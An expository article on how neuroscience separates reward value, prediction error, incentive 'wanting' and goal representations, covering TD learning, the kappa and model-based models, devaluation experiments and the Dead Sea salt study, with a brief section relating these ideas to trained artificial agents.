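# Reward prediction, incentive wanting and goal coding: how animal brains separate them, and what carries over to trained artificial agents

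## The four signals and how neuroscientists tell them apart

Reward is whatever an animal will approach, work for or consume, and it affects the brain in more than one way. A rat that finds food learns which cues came before it, and those cues later begin to attract the rat. Neuroscientists study these effects in the reward system, a set of connected brain structures in which the chemical messenger dopamine plays a large part. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that the dominant theory in the 1980s held that dopamine produced the pleasure of reward. Most researchers on emotion have since dropped that idea. They now work with several signals, which mostly rise and fall together in ordinary life and take some effort to separate in the laboratory.

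### A rat and a lever

In a small chamber, a metal lever slides out of the wall for a few seconds, then retracts, and pellets drop into a dish. The rat inside has been through this many times, and it gets the food whatever it does. Some rats go to the lever and sniff, nibble or bite it, which researchers call sign-tracking. Others go to the dish while the lever is out, which is called goal-tracking, and a third group switches between the two. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, point out that sign-trackers and goal-trackers learn the link between lever and food about equally well. So how well a rat has learned that link does not predict how it will respond to the lever.

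When the lever comes out, the rat predicts a certain amount of reward, and that amount is the lever's value. More generally, value is the future reward expected from a state, a cue or an action, usually discounted for delay, so that a pellet due in two seconds counts for more than one due in a minute. Value doesn't specify which reward is coming. An animal that values grape juice and sugar water equally may still know which of them is on its way, and this is knowledge of outcome identity. To choose between food and water, an animal may also need a common currency, a single scale of value for comparing different kinds of reward.

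Reward prediction error is the difference between what arrives (the reward, plus any new expectation) and the value predicted before it. A pellet that comes on schedule produces no error, a missing pellet produces a negative error, and an extra pellet produces a positive one. The lever's appearance also produces a positive error, because it signals food and the rat could not tell when it would appear. Value and error both jump when the lever appears, which is one reason they are easy to confuse. A second later, value is still high because the rat still expects food, but the error is back at zero because nothing new has happened. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is an algorithm that uses this error to correct value estimates step by step.

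Neither quantity obviously accounts for a rat that gnaws a lever. The gnawing earns nothing, and *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* argues that expectation alone cannot explain a response that no reward reinforces. The sign-tracker's response also involves incentive salience, or "wanting", which is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and approach when the animal encounters it. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on eating, gives three marks of a cue that has acquired this pull: the cue biases attention, the animal will work to get the cue itself, and the cue's presence increases the animal's motivation to seek the reward.

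The quotation marks around "wanting" distinguish it from a considered desire. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a very low dose of cocaine. The users reported that both buttons delivered only saline, but they pressed the cocaine button more often, and some insisted that they had sampled the two equally. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure.

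A goal representation is activity that specifies the outcome or place an animal is pursuing. If an experimenter changes that activity, the animal heads towards another target. Goal-tracking doesn't establish that a rat has a goal representation, because the term only describes the approach to where the food will be, and a rat could walk to the dish out of habit, with no food in mind. Whether a rat goal-tracks also depends on the form of the cue. Ahrens, Ferguson and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Encoding of Incentive Salience in the Ventral Pallidum*, gave rats a lever and a tone that predicted identical food. The lever produced sign-tracking in some rats and goal-tracking in others, while the tone produced goal-tracking in every rat. This is poor evidence that the sign-trackers acquired a goal whenever the cue was a sound. A better test is revaluation, in which the experimenter changes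 the food's value after training (devaluation means lowering the value) and watches what the rat does before it can learn anything new.

Pleasure is separate from the four signals, but people confuse it with all of them. "Liking" is the hedonic reaction to a reward when an animal receives it. Researchers measure it in animals by movements of the face and tongue. Rats, monkeys and human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Robinson and Berridge separated "liking" from "wanting" because rats with almost no dopamine stopped seeking food but still licked their lips when sweet liquid reached their mouths.

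Some researchers separate these signals less sharply. In Rolls's theory of motivation, as presented in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a single specification of the reward explains both the work an animal does to get it and the emotion when it arrives. This would be simpler for evolution, since genes would have to specify each goal only once. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, treats "liking" as a quick, provisional estimate of a good's long-run worth. If Dayan is right, "liking" is more closely related to value than its name suggests, though experimenters would still have to measure the two separately.

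### Two ways of learning from reward

The lever experiment is a case of Pavlovian conditioning, in which a cue comes before a reward whatever the animal does. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, salivated at a sound that preceded food. In instrumental learning, the reward depends on an action. Edward Thorndike put cats in puzzle boxes and concluded that actions with pleasant results become more frequent and actions with unpleasant results become less frequent. The lever experiment would be instrumental if pressing the lever delivered the pellet. A rat that pressed it might then be attracted to the lever, be after the food, or just be repeating what worked. Contact with the lever is fairly clean evidence of attraction only when pressing it doesn't produce food.

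Animals can learn without reward. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount experiments by Edward Tolman and others in which animals picked up associations during unrewarded exploration and used them later. This work led to a distinction between model-free learning, which stores how good a cue or action has proved to be, and model-based learning, which also stores what leads to what. An animal with only model-free learning could value a cue or action without having any outcome in mind.

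### The brain regions

Six parts of the brain supply most of the evidence. Midbrain dopamine neurons, many of them in a small region called the ventral tegmental area, send long fibres forward and release dopamine over much of the front of the brain. One of their main targets is the nucleus accumbens, low in the forebrain, where information about cues and rewards can influence movement. The ventral pallidum receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens, and the activity of its neurons reflects how attractive a cue has become. The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eye sockets and helps an animal to predict and compare outcomes. The hippocampus, a structure essential to memory, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot; while the animal is still it also produces replay, brief and time-compressed sequences of activity that trace out a path.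 The prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, helps to keep track of a task over several steps. (The orbitofrontal cortex is anatomically a part of it, but researchers tend to discuss it separately.)

### Recording and intervening

To record single neurons, an experimenter lowers a thin probe covered with electrodes into the brain and picks up the electrical spikes of nearby cells. Software then sorts the spikes by shape and assigns them to neurons, but the sorting is far from perfect. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, inserted 699 probes in 139 mice and obtained 621,733 units, but only 75,708 passed strict tests of whether a unit was a single, well-isolated neuron.

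Electrodes show when a dopamine neuron fires, which is not quite the same as how much dopamine it releases in its target region. To measure release, researchers modify cells in that region to make a fluorescent sensor, a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it. In a technique called fibre photometry, an optic fibre carries the light out. *GPCR-Based Dopamine Sensors* (Labouesse, Cola and Patriarchi, 2020) reports that these sensors track dopamine at a resolution of less than a second. Because the fibre pools light from many cells, the method can't show differences between neighbouring neurons.

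In people, the usual method is functional magnetic resonance imaging, which is even more indirect. It tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag behind neural activity by a few seconds, and each point in the image averages over a large number of neurons.

Researchers often analyse recordings of any kind with a decoder, a statistical model that they train to estimate a variable, such as the reward an animal expects, from the pattern of activity. The same tool is called a probe when it is used on artificial networks. Recordings and decoders reveal correlations, so researchers have to interfere with the activity to find out what it does.

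The oldest way to intervene in the brain is a lesion, which destroys tissue. Drugs are gentler. Muscimol temporarily quiets neurons near the injection site, and dopamine antagonists block dopamine receptors. Optogenetics is the most precise method. Researchers make chosen cells produce light-sensitive proteins, then switch those cells on or off with light from an implanted fibre. *The Optogenetic Revolution in Cerebellar Investigations* reports that electrical lesions are permanent and hard to localise, that drugs lack precision in time, and that light can silence chosen cells within milliseconds and then let them recover. That speed lets an experimenter silence dopamine neurons while the lever is out but not when the pellet drops.

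Silencing neurons precisely at the fibre tip can also affect activity elsewhere, because neurons are densely connected. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that suppressing one small patch of cortex altered activity at a distance in mixed ways. The immediate cause of a change in behaviour after silencing may therefore lie outside the silenced area.

### Double dissociation

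Heck and colleagues cite several experiments in which dopamine blockers stopped rats from taking up sign-tracking but left goal-tracking alone. The two behaviours may depend on different processes, or they may both depend on one process that sign-tracking needs more of, so that a modest reduction affects sign-tracking first.

A double dissociation rules out that explanation. It requires two interventions, one that impairs function 1 and spares function 2, and another that does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses the textbook example from patients with brain damage, in which lesions in Broca's area impair speech production and lesions in Wernicke's area impair speech comprehension.

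*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that no single process can produce such a pattern, provided that more of the process never makes either function worse. Production is worse after the first lesion than after the second, so the first lesion must have left less of the supposed process. But comprehension is better after the first lesion, so that lesion must also have left more of the process, which is impossible.

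The rat studies still lack the opposite treatment, one that abolishes goal-tracking and spares sign-tracking. Heck and colleagues mention that drugs that block acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, can prevent goal-tracking from developing. Whether these drugs qualify depends on how they affect sign-tracking.

The double dissociation shows that "wanting" and learning are not a single process, but it does not establish that they are separate modules, each in its own piece of tissue. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that double dissociations also occur in distributed systems, such as artificial neural networks, that have no separable components in any strong sense. So when neuroscientists say that "wanting" and learning are separable, it is safest to take them to mean that one can change without the other.

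### Decodable and used

Being able to decode expected reward from a brain region does not show that the region represents expected reward, though many researchers have reasoned as if it did. *Decoding the Brain* calls this inference the "decoder's dictum" and reconstructs the case for it. A linear decoder only adds up weighted activity, which a single downstream neuron could also do, so whatever the decoder extracts is in a form that the brain could use. But this doesn't show that the brain does use it. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives the retina as a counterexample. A powerful enough decoder might classify images from retinal recordings, because everything the animal sees passes through the retina, but nobody would infer that the retina's function is to classify images.

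The problem is acute for reward. Meshulam and colleagues found responses to reward in many neurons across essentially the whole mouse brain, so if being able to decode reward from a region were enough to call it a reward region, nearly every region would qualify.

An experiment on rats shows that neurons in a brain area can track evidence for a choice even when silencing that area barely affects the animal's performance. Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, played clicks from two loudspeakers and rewarded rats for choosing the side with more clicks. Earlier recordings in the same laboratory had found neurons in two areas, one frontal and one parietal, whose activity rose as evidence accumulated. Silencing the frontal area with muscimol made the rats clearly worse at the task, but silencing the parietal area had little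 effect.

The parietal injections did work. On other trials in the same sessions, where the rats heard no clicks and got a reward for either choice, the injections strongly altered what the rats chose.

Finding no effect after silencing a brain area is weaker evidence than finding one, because the brain can compensate. When Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced a parietal area on one side of the brain in monkeys, the animals' decisions became biased, but the bias faded while the area was still silent (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*). Compensation could also explain the rats' results, though it would have had to restore performance on the click trials while leaving the free choices disturbed. This is why the definition of a goal representation requires that changing the activity redirects behaviour, which a decoder alone cannot show.

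### Trained agents

TD learning is also used in computer science. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it in the 1980s, and Dudhabhate and Costa note that programs trained with it went on to play backgammon and chess at master level. A trained agent is a program, now usually an artificial neural network, that takes in observations and selects actions. Training adjusts its settings so that it gets more reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In many agents, a part called the actor uses the policy to choose actions, and another part, the critic, estimates value and so provides the error from which the actor learns.

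The critic's value estimate shows how much reward to expect, but not what the agent is pursuing. For example, if an agent has learned to leave mazes where the exit was always green, its value estimate rises as it nears the exit, whether it pursues exits or green things. In a new maze with a green wall at one end and a grey exit at the other, an agent that pursues green things would go to the wall instead of the exit. To predict what the agent will do in unfamiliar surroundings, or to redirect it, we need to know its target as well as its value estimate.

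## Formal models and where their predictions part

A sign-tracker's attraction to the lever might depend only on the value it has learned for the lever, or it might also depend on how hungry the rat is now. Researchers have formalized both ideas, along with a third in which the rat infers the lever's value from what it knows about the food. The three models make the same predictions in many situations, but their predictions differ when an experimenter changes the reward's size, the reward's location or the animal's bodily state.

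### The prediction error, step by step

TD learning divides experience into states. A state can be a situation, such as "lever out", or a position in a maze. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state s. Each time it moves from s to the next state, s′, it computes a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that the learner collected in s. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and at γ = 0.9 a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now. The learner then corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of the error, where α is the learning rate:

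V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Value is an infinite sum (the reward now, plus γ times the next one, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on), and no animal can observe all of it. TD learning therefore uses the estimate V(s′) in place of everything after the first step. This estimate may be badly wrong at first, but it improves as the estimates for later states improve.

Suppose a pellet is worth 1, α is 0.5, and the wait is short enough to set γ at 1. The lever comes out at unpredictable times, so we can hold the value of the moment before it at 0. On the first trial the lever has no value yet, so its appearance produces no error. The pellet produces an error of 1, which raises the lever's value to 0.5. On the second trial the lever's appearance produces an error of 0.5, because the rat has moved from a state worth 0 to a state worth 0.5. The pellet now produces an error of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and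 the lever's value rises to 0.75. On the third trial the errors are 0.75 at the lever and 0.25 at the pellet. By the tenth they are 0.998 and 0.002, so nearly all the error has moved from the reward to the cue. If the experimenter now withholds the pellet, there is an error of about −1 at the moment the pellet should have dropped.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, linked the reward prediction error to the activity of dopamine neurons. Most later models build on that link, but in a recent rival model, animals learn by looking back from a reward to its likely causes.

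### Incentive salience as learned value

In 2003, McClure, Daw and Montague, in *A computational substrate for incentive salience*, proposed that TD learning already contains incentive salience. On their account, the incentive salience of a cue simply is its learned value, V. Dopamine carries δ, which corrects V and also makes the animal more or less likely to take the action it is considering. They gave the chance of accepting an action as

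P = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(δ − d)))

where c is a scaling constant and d is the strength of a drug that blocks dopamine. If c is 1 and there is no drug, an action with an error of zero has a chance of 0.5 each time it comes up. With d = 1 the chance falls to 0.27, so a simulated rat hesitates more at every step.

This fits an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp, in which rats ran along a runway to reach sugar water. Interfering with dopamine made the rats run slowly, but they drank normal amounts when the experimenters moved them to the bottle. The model also explains a slower drug effect. Wise and colleagues gave rats a low dose of a dopamine blocker, and the rats ran normally at first, then slowed down over a second day of testing a week later. In the model, the drug subtracts a little from every error, so a reward that arrives exactly as expected produces a small negative error, and V gradually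 falls. McClure and colleagues pointed out that the informal version of incentive salience gave no clear prediction here.

The weakness of the proposal is that V changes only with experience. If a rat learned about food while hungry, V for the food cue should stay the same after a large meal until the rat eats the food again and finds it less rewarding. Yet Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that feeding rats to satiety quickly reduced the dopamine that a food cue released, without any new pairing of cue and food. The Dead Sea salt experiment is a bigger problem for the proposal. Rats that had learned to avoid a lever approached it as soon as they developed a salt appetite, before they had tasted salt in that state, although a negative V should have kept them away.

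### A factor for the state of the body

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, kept the learned value unchanged and added a factor, κ (kappa), for the animal's current bodily state. κ is 1 if the animal is in the same state as during training, greater than 1 if an appetite or a drug has increased its motivation, and between 0 and 1 if it is sated. The model recalculates the cue's pull from κ and the learned value each time the animal meets the cue, so the pull can change as soon as the animal's state does.

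In the model's multiplicative form, the pull of a state is κr + γV(s′), and in its additive form, it is r + log κ + γV(s′). When a cue leads straight to a reward and no later reward is expected, these reduce to κV and V + log κ. Both forms equal the ordinary learned value when κ is 1.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a cue for sugar and a cue for very salty water, with learned values approaching 1.3 and −1.3 respectively, then changed κ. If a salt appetite raises κ to 5, the multiplicative form takes the salt cue from −1.3 to −6.5, which predicts that the rat will avoid the lever more than before. Lowering κ to 0.1 gives −0.13, which is closer to zero but still negative, as it would be for any positive κ.

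The additive form can turn a repellent cue attractive. With κ = 5 and natural logarithms, the cue's pull becomes −1.3 + log 5 ≈ −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31. The sign changes at κ ≈ 3.7, where log κ = 1.3. A weaker appetite, with κ = 2, would leave the cue mildly repellent at about −0.61.

Zhang and colleagues rejected the seemingly simpler option of letting κ go negative because it would reverse the order of preferences within a family of rewards. For example, if three salt solutions are worth −0.5, −1 and −1.5, multiplying by −1 turns the worst into the best, while adding 2 makes all three positive and keeps their order. They argued that preserving the order is more realistic, because the best of a group often remains the best when the value of the whole group changes sign.

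The additive form has a different problem. At κ = 5, it gives a pull of 1.61 to a cue that predicts nothing, unless κ is limited to cues for salt. Zhang and colleagues did limit it, using a separate κ for each appetite, but they listed how the brain matches appetites to cues as an unsolved problem. They used the additive form where a value changes sign and the multiplicative form elsewhere, which lets the model describe more results but makes it harder to refute. They acknowledged that the multiplicative form might be enough for salt if "wanting" only rises from a low level and never becomes negative. Even then, the starting level could not be exactly zero, because multiplying zero by κ gives zero.

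The model makes a more distinctive prediction about sequences. Suppose a tone comes before a lever and the lever before a pellet worth 1, with γ = 0.9. After training, the lever is worth 1 and the tone 0.9. If κ then doubles, the multiplicative form raises the lever's pull to 2 but leaves the tone's at 0.9, because κ acts only on the immediate reward. Doubling the pellet would eventually double both.

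Zhang and colleagues used data from rats trained with two cues in a row before sugar. In untreated rats, neurons in the ventral pallidum fired most to the first cue. Amphetamine, or heavy doses of it weeks earlier, shifted firing towards the second cue. The shift appeared on the first presentations, and the neurons' response to the sugar did not change. The κ model predicts this result if the second cue is "wanted" more than the first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion depends on that assumption, but the rats' behaviour supports the assumption, since they poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second cue.

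### Recomputing value from a known outcome

In the model-based alternative, the animal values the lever by looking ahead to the particular outcomes it expects and asking what they are worth to it now. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, set out the calculation, which with discounting is

V(s, B) = r(s, B) + γ Σ P(s′|s) r(s′, B) + …

B is the animal's bodily state, and r(s, B) is the value of the outcome in state s given B. P(s′|s) is the probability that s′ follows s, and Σ adds over every possible next state. The sum then continues to states two steps ahead, three steps ahead and so on. A rat that knows the lever brings salt can use the current value of salt in this sum and immediately get a positive value for the lever.

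Dayan and Berridge argued that the κ model already needs most of this knowledge. To apply the right κ, the animal must know that the lever predicts salt rather than sugar, separate the immediate reward from everything that comes later, and know which state comes next. A single learned value contains none of this information. They therefore saw the κ equation as a shortcut in which the animal looks one step ahead, taking its current needs into account, and relies on stored values for the rest. Chess programs use a similar shortcut because searching every line of play to the end would take too long.

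Berridge co-wrote both papers, and they disagree less than they first appear to. Zhang and colleagues compared their model to looking one step ahead, but they doubted that a full search could explain "wanting", because "wanting" comes and goes with the cue. In one type of test, rats pressed a lever for sugar in bursts while a cue was present and slowed down as soon as it ended, though the drug that had strengthened the effect was still active. It would be odd for an animal to work out that sugar is worth having and then drop the idea each time a sound stops. This is a good objection to treating incentive salience as only a model-based value, but a weaker one to Dayan and Berridge, who were mainly concerned with how the animal arrives at the value rather than how the value turns into "wanting".

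Their account also leaves unexplained how salt gains its new value. The rats had only ever found very salty water disgusting, so a search of their memories would turn up nothing pleasant about it. Dayan and Berridge said that nobody had yet proposed a full algorithm for this. The process may not require much planning, since rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they have learned about salt when they need it. One simple possibility is Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which the cue activates some of the brain's sensory response to the reward. The body's need for salt could then act directly on that response.

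Dayan and Berridge also raised a difficulty in testing these models. When an animal keeps pursuing a food after the experimenter has devalued it, researchers usually infer that the animal relies on a stored value, but it might instead be using a model in which the outcome has become vague. A person who smells cooking in the street may want to eat without knowing what the dish is, and bad news about one dish would not put them off. After long training, a rat might similarly expect "something tasty" instead of a specific food. So a response to devaluation is stronger evidence that an animal knows something about the outcome than a lack of response is evidence that it isn't using a model.

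### A separate value for each need

Knowledge of the outcome need not amount to a model of the world. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, proposed that animals run TD learning several times in parallel, once for each type of reward, and add up the results according to what they need at the moment:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

V₁ might be the amount of food the animal expects and V₂ the amount of salt, with m₁ and m₂ as their current weights. When a need changes, its weight changes too, which immediately changes the values of all the relevant cues. The animal doesn't have to know which event follows the lever, only how much salt tends to follow it in total.

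van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, gave a natural definition of such a weight: the level of a resource that the body should have, minus the level it has now. The weight on salt is then negative in a rat with plenty of salt and positive in a rat that lacks it. If the lever predicts one unit of salt and the weight is −1.3, the lever is worth −1.3, as in the κ simulation. If depletion moves the weight to +1, the lever is worth +1 straight away. This is a multiplication, and it succeeds where multiplying by κ failed because it acts on an amount of salt. κ acts on a learned worth that already has a minus sign in it.

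Under this proposal, an animal can revalue a reward only if it has already kept a separate tally for it. Millidge and colleagues assumed that evolution has built in a tally for salt, which is plausible because the body needs salt so badly, but less plausible for an arbitrary flavour of pellet. The proposal also differs from the κ model in its predictions for the tone and the lever. Doubling the weight on food would double the value of both cues, and a full model-based calculation would also double both. The amphetamine results favour the κ model on this point. So do older findings, cited by Dayan and Berridge, that revaluing a reward affects cues paired directly with it more than cues that animals learned about through other cues.

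To pass the Dead Sea test, an animal has to take its bodily state into account when it evaluates the cue, and it needs some record of which reward the cue predicts. A model in which bodily state affects the reward can still fail. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita, 2022) defines a reward as whatever brings the body closer to its ideal state, so salt is rewarding to a depleted animal and punishing to one with too much. But the model stores one value for each action. Salt began to punish the simulated mouse, and the value of doing nothing began to rise, only after the mouse overshot its ideal sodium level at about 80 trials. Such an animal would regulate its salt well enough over time, but it would fail the Dead Sea test because it corrects its stored values by trial and error.

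### Value and goal in a corridor

These changes in value can all occur without changing where an animal is heading. For example, an agent in a corridor of five cells can step left or right, and the run ends when it collects a reward of 1 in the rightmost cell. If γ is 0.9 and the agent takes the shortest route, the values from left to right are 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, but the correct action in every cell before the last is to step right.

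If the reward doubles, every value doubles once the agent has learned about the change, and the middle cell is worth 1.62. The agent keeps the same target and should still step right from every cell, because multiplying all the values by the same positive number doesn't change which neighbour is better.

If the reward returns to 1 but moves to the left-hand end, the values reverse their order, to 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. The middle cell is still two steps from the reward, so its value remains 0.81, but the correct action there is now to step left. The agent's value estimate in that cell therefore doesn't show that the target has moved, even though it changed a lot earlier, when the target stayed the same.

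We can write this by adding the goal, g, to the notation. V(s, g) is the value of state s to an agent pursuing g. The policy π(a|s, g) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when pursuing g. In the middle cell, V(middle, left end) and V(middle, right end) are both 0.81. For an agent that always acts correctly, π(step right | middle, right end) is 1 and π(step right | middle, left end) is 0.

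These figures describe agents that have finished learning or already know where the reward is. A TD learner takes time to reach these values. Suppose the reward has just moved to the left-hand end, but the agent keeps going to the right-hand end with α = 0.5. The first run produces an error of −1 at the empty end cell, whose value falls from 1 to 0.5. On the second run, the neighbouring cell's value falls from 0.9 to 0.675. The middle cell's value doesn't begin to drop until the third run. Once the agent has found the reward on the left and learned the new route, the middle cell's value returns to 0.81. A model-based agent that saw someone move the reward could turn round immediately.

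A value readout may still reveal the goal. An observer who can read the values of several cells can see in which direction value rises. With the reward on the right, the cell to the right of the middle is worth 0.9 and the cell to the left 0.729, and with the reward on the left these figures swap. An observer can also track the agent's value estimate over time, since it rises with each step towards the target. If the agent chooses actions by comparing the values of neighbouring cells, changing those values would redirect it.

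With unequal rewards, a decoder could also identify the goal perfectly from activity that carries only value. If the reward is 2 at the right-hand end and 1 at the left-hand end, the middle cell is worth 1.62 to an agent heading right and 0.81 to an agent heading left. To show that activity carries the goal itself, an experimenter would have to make the two rewards equally valuable and equally far away, then check that the decoder still works.

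Millidge and colleagues simulated a similar task in a room of 36 squares with three objects, only one of which was valuable at any time. Their agent kept a separate value map for each object. When the valuable object changed, the agent adapted quickly by changing the weights on its maps, though it still needed some retraining. An ordinary TD agent had to relearn its values. The weights play the role of g in such an agent. Doubling all of them doubles the value without changing where the agent goes, but shifting weight from one object to another changes its destination.

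The table shows what each model predicts. "Relearns" means that nothing changes until the agent has received the reward, or failed to receive it, under the new conditions.

| Model | The reward doubles in size | Bodily state changes | The reward moves to the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value only (McClure and colleagues) | Relearns; all values end up doubled, with the same target | Relearns | Relearns; heads for the old end at first |
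| κ model (Zhang and colleagues) | Relearns, as above | The pull of a cue directly before the reward changes at once; its sign can change only in the additive form | Relearns, as above |
| Model-based value (Dayan and Berridge) | All values double as soon as the agent knows the new size; same target | Values change at once and can change sign, if the agent can work out what the outcome is now worth | Turns round as soon as it knows the new place |
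| Separate value for each need (Millidge and colleagues) | Relearns | Values of all cues for that reward change at once and can change sign | Relearns, unless it already has a map for the new target |
| Reward as return to balance (Uchida and colleagues) | Relearns; a bigger portion can overshoot the body's need | The reward's worth changes at once, but actions change only after new experience | Relearns |
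| Explicit goal, V(s, g) and π(a\|s, g) | Values double after learning; same actions | Actions change if the new state changes g | Once g changes, the correct action in the middle cell reverses and its value stays at 0.81 |

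## Behavioural tests that change what a reward is worth

The formal models' predictions differ most clearly when a reward's worth has changed but the animal has had no chance to learn from it. Psychologists have set up this situation for decades, usually by making a food worth less to the animal.

### Train, devalue, test

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Control rats received the pellets and the injections at separate times. Once the first group had developed an aversion to the pellets, the experimenters returned all the rats to the lever, which no longer produced anything. The rats with the aversion pressed less than the controls.

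Experimenters must withhold the pellets during the test, because if a rat pressed, tasted a nasty pellet and then pressed less, trial and error would explain the change. They usually offer the food afterwards to check that the animal has gone off it. They can also devalue a food without illness by letting the animal eat its fill just before the test.

The rat had not pressed the lever since the pellets became unpleasant, so a stored value for pressing would not have changed. To press less, the rat had to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that they are now unpleasant. Psychologists call such pressing goal-directed because it depends on the outcome the rat expects and on that outcome's current value to it. If the rat presses as much as the controls, they call the pressing a habit, meaning that the lever or the chamber triggers it without the outcome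 playing any part. Habits are more likely after long training or when pressing faster earns little extra food.

A rat might also press less because illness has dulled its appetite for everything. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments in which Robert Rescorla addressed this problem by using two actions. His rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. After he paired one food with illness, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it, whereas a general loss of appetite should have reduced both actions.

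### Tasting the outcome again

Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that devaluation often fails to change an action until the animal has tasted the outcome again. They trained thirsty rats to press for sugar solution in a single session, then made them ill. In a later test without sugar, only the rats that had been able to drink the solution again after the illness pressed less. The animal has to learn the outcome's new value by consuming it, a process Balleine and Dickinson called incentive learning.

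The same is true of changes in bodily state. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained four groups of seven rats to press a lever for a flavoured drink when they were not thirsty, then tested some of them after 22.5 hours without water. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had already tried the drink while thirsty. They had tried it in separate cages with no lever, so they had learned about the drink but nothing new about pressing. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, both thirsty groups pressed at similarly high rates. Evidently the rats that had not tried the drink while thirsty valued it just as much once they did, but had not known in advance that they would.

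In a further experiment, Lopez and Paredes-Olay gave rats two levers for two different drinks. Once thirsty, the rats favoured the lever for the drink they had previously tasted while thirsty. Balleine had earlier found the same pattern for hunger. Rats had to learn both that a food was better when they were hungry and that it was worse when they were full.

Rescorla's rats are an exception, since they changed their behaviour without tasting the reward again. Balleine and colleagues traced the difference to the apparatus. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Flap pushing changed immediately after devaluation, but lever pressing did not. Rescorla's chambers had no flap, so the lever press was the last thing a rat did before collecting its reward.

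In one experiment, 16 thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half the rats became ill straight afterwards and half six hours later, too late for them to associate the illness with the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats that had become ill straight away performed the second action less than the other rats did, but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, letting rats taste the sugar again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

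These results weaken the usual inference that unchanged responding indicates a habit. The earlier action looked like a habit in the standard test, but it declined after the rats tasted the sugar, without any new experience of the action. A true habit should not have declined under these conditions. The rats apparently knew all along that the action produced sugar, but were relying on an outdated estimate of the sugar's value.

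### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Other rats have responded to a new bodily state at once, without tasting anything first. In the best-known case, *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with a lever that slid out of the wall along with a sound (this is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who co-wrote the review of addiction). When the lever retracted, a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was 9% sodium chloride, about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats gaped in disgust. A different lever and sound predicted sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing.

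The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, two drugs that mimic the effects of a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the rats saw the levers again, but no liquid came.

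When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They all stayed within 8 centimetres of it afterwards, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers. Over 80% of the rats also made "liking" movements, such as licking their lips, towards the end of the salt lever's presentations.

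Robinson and Berridge gave the rats the salt water again only after these trials. The rats now showed mostly "liking" reactions to it, and less than half as much disgust as before. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction, though they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test.

Only twelve rats were tested, but the change was large and appeared in essentially every one. Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. Rats that saw the lever while short of salt had far more Fos in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area than rats that were short of salt but did not see the lever. These groups were small, and the increase in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically significant. Like neural recordings, Fos measurements provide only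 correlational evidence.

A stored TD value cannot explain the approach, because the rats had not encountered the lever or the salt water since learning to avoid the lever. Even repeated presentations of the lever without salt would only have moved the value towards zero, not made it positive. With a learning rate of 0.5, for example, a value of −1.3 would rise to −0.65 after one presentation and −0.325 after two.

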